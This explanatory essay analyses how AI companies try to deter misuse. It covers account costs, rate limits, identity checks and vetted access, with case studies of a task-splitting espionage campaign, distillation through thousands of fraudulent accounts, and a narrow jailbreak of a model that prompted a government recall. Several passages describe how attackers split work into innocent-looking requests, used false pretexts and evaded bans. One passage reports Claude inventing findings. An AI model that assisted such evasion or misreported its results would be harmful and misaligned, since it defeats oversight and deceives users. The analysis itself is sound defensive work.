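Attackers have many alternatives to the accounts and messages that safeguards target. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) looked for a part of the spam business that would be harder to replace. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam over three months in 2010 and traced the shops behind them, which sold medicines, software and imitation luxury goods. They then attempted 120 purchases and were able to identify the bank receiving the payment in 76 of them.

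Three banks handled the payments for more than 95 per cent of the spam-advertised goods, measured by the amount of spam that promoted them. One of the three, in Azerbaijan, handled over 60 per cent. Other parts of the business were also concentrated, and one company had registered almost 40 per cent of the domain names. But a spammer could replace a domain name for about a dollar, and a thousand hijacked computers cost between $5 and $200. Opening a new account to take card payments took days or weeks, and few banks would accept such customers.

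The researchers didn't persuade any bank to cut off a spammer, so their percentages show how much business such an intervention could interrupt. When they placed more orders over the next four months, many of the shops still used the same banks, but others had switched. Herley's observation that criminals run short of people to move stolen money, rather than of stolen passwords, also suggests that handling money is the bottleneck.

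Banks can make fraud more expensive whichever AI model the fraudster uses, which no AI company's safeguard can do. A fraudster who switches to an open-weight model avoids the company's monitors and account fees, but still has to collect money from victims. Banks have less power over someone who wants to build a weapon, because there are no sales to interrupt. The hardest thing for that person to replace may be laboratory equipment or materials, which an AI company doesn't control.

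### Misuse that needs only a few requests

Raising costs worked against spam, to the extent that it did, because spammers need enormous volume and earn almost nothing per message. Some AI misuse also takes many requests, such as copying a model, running thousands of fake profiles, or searching obscure software for flaws. Charging a few cents per account, or capping each account's use so that attackers must keep buying more accounts, can make the least profitable of these projects not worth doing.

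Attackers in the experiments on splitting used five to twelve requests per task. If an AI account required only a text-message check, a separate identity for each of twelve requests would cost about $1 to $1.50 in total at the prices in the Cambridge index. If the service also closed an account after every refusal, the sixteen accounts lost in the earlier four-piece example would cost less than $2 at these prices. At $20 per account, the loss would be $320, which might discourage a small scam.

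Charging per message was meant to deter spammers because they send far more messages than most people. But an attacker who needs only twelve requests may use an AI service less than an ordinary customer does. If each request cost an extra cent, a customer who made 500 requests a month would pay $5, while the attacker would pay 12 cents. Laurie and Clayton worried about the burden on a minority of unusually active legitimate senders, but here a charge high enough to deter the attacker would burden almost every customer.

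If a service charges for each new account, an attacker who splits a task across many accounts pays more than an honest newcomer, but the charge burdens the newcomer too. Refunding the money after a few months of good behaviour would help newcomers, but a careful attacker would also get it back, because the service has no reason to keep the money if each piece of the task looks innocent.

Rate limits can still make a small project harder if it needs many requests to prepare. FAR.AI's random search over 1,000 candidate jailbreaks took at least 40,000 requests per model. With a daily cap of 100 requests per account, making 40,000 in one day would take 400 accounts, which would cost $40 at 10 cents each or $8,000 at $20 each. Rate limits can also hinder attackers who use trial and error to find a version of a request that the model will answer, since they may need thousands of attempts to get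 a dozen answers.

An AI agent that works on a harmful task for hours may call the model thousands of times, even if its user typed only one instruction. A cap on the model's total work could slow the task when a cap on typed instructions would not. But legitimate customers also use agents for long tasks, so a lower cap would interrupt their work too.

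## Incidents and access controls at AI companies

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that hackers were using AI agents for espionage. Its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Anthropic's Claude model to target about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group had broken into a handful of them.

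### An espionage campaign made of ordinary-looking tasks

The group built software that divided each intrusion into technical tasks and gave them to separate Claude agents. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and only the group's software had the whole plan and all the results. The operators also falsely told Claude they worked for security companies and were testing defences. This probably helped them get past refusals, so the case doesn't show how well splitting tasks works alone.

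Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work. In one example, the agents spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving their work. Even if every hour of the agents' work needed ten minutes of review, one person could supervise six such operations at once.

The sustained activity also eventually triggered Anthropic's detection. At the peak, the agents made thousands of requests, several per second. Someone who needed only a dozen answers would not produce that much activity.

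Anthropic spent the next ten days working out the extent of the campaign. It banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. By then some of the intrusions had succeeded, and the group appears to have passed its access to other teams. The warnings may have protected the victims more than the bans did, because a warned organisation can look for the intruders and shut them out, while a ban can't undo an intrusion that has already succeeded.

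Claude's mistakes also hindered the attackers. It often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, reporting passwords that didn't work or "secret" information that was already public. The attackers had to check everything, which added work. No safeguard caused this, and defenders can't count on it lasting as models become more reliable.

After the campaign, Anthropic improved its filters for detecting hacking and began building systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier. It did not publish how many accounts the group used or how many requests Claude refused, so nobody outside the company can estimate how much money and effort the group needed to evade its safeguards.

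### Job applications and harmless pieces of code

Volume is a much weaker clue when the requests are ordinary, such as asking for help with a job application. In *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (February 2025), OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts potentially used to get jobs by deception. The activity resembled schemes in which North Korean workers get remote computing jobs under false identities. Millions of honest applicants want the same help, so a service can't identify the fraud from the request alone.

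Four months later, OpenAI banned more accounts for similar activity, according to *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). It could not determine the location or nationality of the people using them. Some may have been contractors whom the main group hired to handle applications and operate equipment, including inside the United States. OpenAI didn't establish whether anyone from the first case had returned, but this kind of fraud continued after the earlier bans.

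A hacking case from October 2025 comes closer to a decomposition attack. According to Briefly's *OpenAI Disrupts Russian, North Korean, and Chinese Hackers Misusing ChatGPT for Cyberattacks*, the operator had ChatGPT write pieces of code that were not malicious on their own, then assembled them. But the operator used only a few accounts and kept returning to the same code in different conversations, so OpenAI could connect the conversations.

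Attackers also combine AI services from different companies. In the October 2025 edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, OpenAI reported that more of the groups it disrupted appeared to be using several AI models. One was a propaganda operation, probably from Russia, that had returned after an earlier disruption. It used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video models. OpenAI could ban the operation's ChatGPT accounts but not any accounts it used elsewhere to make the videos.

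### Copying a model through thousands of accounts

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of copying Claude's abilities through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers often do this legitimately with their own models, but Anthropic's terms forbid competitors from doing it with Claude.

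| Company | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million |

*Anthropic's own counts.*

These figures add up to about 16.6 million exchanges, which agrees with Anthropic's total of "over 16 million". The companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, averaging roughly 690 exchanges each. Outsiders can't check whether Anthropic attributed the accounts correctly. Anthropic also competes with the three companies and used the findings to argue for export controls on computer chips. Just Security reports that OpenAI separately told a committee of the US Congress that DeepSeek employees had found ways round its access restrictions.

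Anthropic linked the accounts partly through their requests. Variations of the same request, all aimed at one narrow ability, arrived tens of thousands of times. Anthropic also used shared payment methods, coordinated timing, network addresses and information from other companies. Payment records can link accounts even in cases where Sun and colleagues proved that the requests alone can't.

Bans had little lasting effect on the supply of accounts. The copiers bought access from resellers that ran large networks of fraudulent accounts and replaced each account Anthropic banned. One reseller had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with those of other customers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

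Anthropic responded by improving its detection and tightening checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which the copiers had exploited most. In a June 10 letter to two US senators, it then accused people linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory of an even larger campaign. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* puts the campaign at almost 25,000 accounts and more than 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* reports that the campaign targeted software engineering and the reasoning that agents need.

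If all 25,000 accounts were active for the whole 45 days, they averaged about 26 exchanges a day each. A busy legitimate customer could easily have as many, so a usage limit low enough to stop these accounts would also stop ordinary work. At $20 each, the accounts would have cost $500,000, which a large company might gladly pay to avoid developing the same abilities itself.

The campaign shows that the new checks did not stop copying. They may have made it more expensive, but Anthropic hasn't published what the copiers paid for accounts before and after the change.

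### The Las Vegas bombing

A criminal can use a chatbot without gaining much from it. On 1 January 2025, a man shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck packed with fireworks and fuel outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. The vehicle exploded, and several people had minor injuries. Police said he had asked ChatGPT questions while planning the attack. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him information already available on the internet and had warned him against harmful or illegal activities.

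Both statements can be true, because the police established that the man used ChatGPT and OpenAI disputed that he needed it. If a search engine would have given him the same facts as quickly, the uplift was close to zero and a refusal would only have changed where he looked. ChatGPT may have saved him some time by collecting the facts in one place, but neither the police nor OpenAI published a measurement of the time saved. The public evidence also doesn't show that he split up his questions to avoid refusals.

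### What case reports leave out

Companies publish the cases they find most instructive. In an Associated Press story carried by WDBO, Anthropic says that its published cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has identified. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, ranging from fraud to biological misuse. Such collections can show what some attackers tried, but not how common their methods are.

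A larger sample has a similar problem if it includes only people who were caught. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that how attackers coordinate AI agents is now a better way to tell high-risk attackers from low-risk ones than their technical skill. But automated safeguards or investigators had flagged every account in the sample, so attackers who split their tasks well enough to look like ordinary customers would be missing from it.

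Suppose a company finds 100 harmful campaigns in a year. It could publish the same report whether there were 110 campaigns in total or 1,000. If it finds 200 the following year, misuse may have doubled, or the company may have become better at detecting it.

The accounts of the espionage and copying campaigns also leave out what the attackers paid, how long they spent getting past safeguards, and what they did after losing access. Anthropic acknowledges that it has information only about the use of Claude. It would still record the ban as successful if the espionage group switched to an open-weight model the next day and kept attacking the same victims.

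Companies could learn more by tracking what happens after a ban, as Thomas and colleagues did when they kept buying fake Twitter accounts. They could also work together to check whether a group banned by one company reappears at another.

### Proving who the customer is

A ban sets an attacker back by the effort of getting another account, so companies try to tie accounts to something harder to replace. In April 2025, OpenAI introduced an identity check for organisations seeking API access to its most advanced models. The check accepted government documents from a list of countries, and each document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. An attacker who wanted a dozen verified organisations at once would need documents from a dozen people.

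The fraudulent job applications suggest one limit of such checks. A group that can hire contractors in the United States to operate equipment may also be able to hire people to verify accounts with their own genuine documents. These people face some risk of exposure, which makes the scheme more expensive, but their documents don't identify the person directing the scheme.

Honest users who have no accepted document, or who come from a country that isn't on the list, can't gain access through good behaviour. Someone who has a passport but doesn't want a company to store a copy of it must choose between privacy and access. The checks that Anthropic tightened after the copying campaigns apply to students, security researchers and new companies, which often rely on cheap access and may have few records to prove who they are.

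An extreme example of the problem came in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to keep two models from all foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide to the order, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need ways to establish users' nationality. Companies that add such checks will have to collect more personal information from all users.

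### Vetted access

Another way to separate legitimate users from attackers is to give only trusted users a model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model and were both released on June 9, 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable has strong safeguards for general use. Mythos has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work.

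When legitimate and malicious users make the same harmless-looking request, a company can vet the customer instead of the question. A security team and a criminal may both ask for help finding flaws in a program, but only the team has an organisation that can vouch for it and lose its access later. Anthropic can withdraw access if something goes wrong. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports, citing a source close to Anthropic, that the company revoked access to Mythos in a case involving a global telecom company. OpenAI described a similar arrangement in 2025 for vetted institutions doing life science research.

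Established organisations benefit most from this. An independent researcher may do equally useful work but have no employer to confirm it, and a small hospital in a poor country may need better security but have no one who can apply. On June 26, the US government first allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos, but only for a set of US organisations. Anthropic said it was working to extend access to international partners.

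For people outside the programme, Anthropic's filters block some requests that are probably benign so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Anthropic calls this a "safety margin" and made it much larger for Fable than for any earlier model. The company admits that this frustrates users, but argues that the margin let it make the model's other abilities available to the general public.

When Fable blocks a request, it also tells the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A legitimate user who is blocked by mistake therefore still gets the older model's answer. That answer may be just as good for easy work, but a researcher who needs abilities that only the newest model has still loses access to them. Anthropic also invited security researchers to submit possible jailbreaks through HackerOne, a service for reporting flaws, which gives people outside the partner programme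 a recognised way to contribute.

### Keeping records and sharing them

Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to find attacks that its filters miss. The company acknowledges in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that this "carries real costs for us with customers", but says it needs the data to study and fix jailbreaks. A law firm or hospital that has promised its clients that nobody else will store their information might have to avoid the model.

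In the copying investigation, Anthropic used details attached to requests to trace the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers. Investigators could use the same kind of information to identify a journalist or political activist who has good reasons to remain anonymous. Keeping less data or restricting who can search it would reduce that danger but make some attacks harder to trace.

Anthropic also shares technical signs of misuse with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. This addresses the problem OpenAI found in 2025, when attackers used several models and no single company had all the evidence. In the copying cases, other companies had seen some of the same people and behaviour, which made Anthropic more confident in its conclusions.

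Sharing bans can also spread mistakes. Suppose five companies each wrongly ban one customer in 1,000. If their mistakes are independent, almost nobody loses all five services, but if they copy each other's bans, anyone wrongly banned by one company loses all five. Companies can limit this harm by sharing evidence, each investigating it themselves, and letting banned customers appeal.

### The Claude Fable 5 jailbreak

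Anthropic argued in its June 12 statement that perfect resistance to jailbreaks probably isn't possible for any company. For Fable, it aimed to make universal jailbreaks very expensive, keep other jailbreaks narrow, and use monitoring to catch successful attacks quickly. Outside and internal testers had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable's safeguards and had found no universal jailbreak.

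Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then found a narrower one. Its researchers got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Amazon told the US government, which then ran its own tests, according to a US official.

On June 12, three days after the release, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the government eventually gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). White House adviser David Sacks said that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused (Fortune, 2026). The Axios source denied that the company had refused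 to resolve the issue.

The Commerce Department's order arrived that evening. A US official confirmed it to the press, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Greenberg Traurig describes it as the first known use of US export controls of this kind.

Anthropic and officials disagreed about how much uplift the bypass provided. Anthropic found that older and weaker models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the demonstration. Fortune reported that officials rejected this argument and maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous hacking abilities.

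Many security experts sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, wrote that she had seen Amazon's findings and that the prompts supported defensive work, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Signatories of an open letter to the government argued that models of this class were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, SC Media reported. They also complained that the order took the best models away from defenders, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026).

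If Anthropic's tests were right, this jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't have gotten from other models. There was still an argument for caution, because Fable shared its underlying model with Mythos, which Anthropic described as better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws. Officials had only just learned of the bypass and could not be sure that a small change wouldn't expose more of those abilities. That uncertainty would more easily justify a short pause for testing than a permanent ban.

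Anthropic sent engineers to Washington. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency judged the company's first changes inadequate, the US official told Axios, but several agencies approved later ones. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable became available again the next day.

The main change was a new filter that Anthropic says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases. If exactly 1 per cent of attempts got through and attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success in 69 tries. Anthropic says the answers that get through may not contain enough detail to help an attacker. It also says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

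The new filter flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic didn't say how much more often. CyberScoop expected this to make Fable even harder to use for defensive security. The security benefit is doubtful by Anthropic's own account, because Fable sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which had found the same flaws and written the same demonstration in the company's tests.

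In practice, the government demanded that Anthropic prevent a known jailbreak, but it did not require proof that Fable could resist every attack, which no company could have given. It did not accept Anthropic's argument that the safeguards took enough effort to defeat and that this bypass gave attackers little. Anthropic warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt nearly all new releases if the government applied the same standard to every company.

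Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. There were no settled rules for licensing models, although the word "approve" suggests a licensing process. Axios reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was on hold at the time while OpenAI held its own daily talks with the government. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, said on LinkedIn that the episode showed the risks of improvised policymaking. Anthropic said that it supported giving the government power to block unsafe models if the law set out a fair and transparent process.

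Both sides began moving towards a graded standard during the dispute. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic and the White House move from standoff* (2026), summarising a Politico report, describes talks on how to judge the severity of a jailbreak and when the government should step in. Anthropic's draft, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, has four criteria.

| Criterion | A jailbreak is more serious if |
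|---|---|
| Capability gain | It gives much more help than existing tools, including weaker models |
| Breadth | It works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes little effort to turn into an attack |
| Discoverability | Other people can easily find or obtain it |

*The draft standard, from Anthropic.*

The first criterion measures uplift, and the last two indicate how few resources the next attacker would need. By this standard, Amazon's technique would score low on capability gain if Anthropic's comparison with other models was correct. A government that adopted the standard would accept that some successful jailbreaks don't justify withdrawing a model.

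The draft does not yet cover misuse that is split into harmless-looking requests, because it grades only techniques that get a model to do something its safeguards should block. A government that relied on it alone could approve a model that still carried out legitimate-looking tasks like those the espionage group used in 2025.
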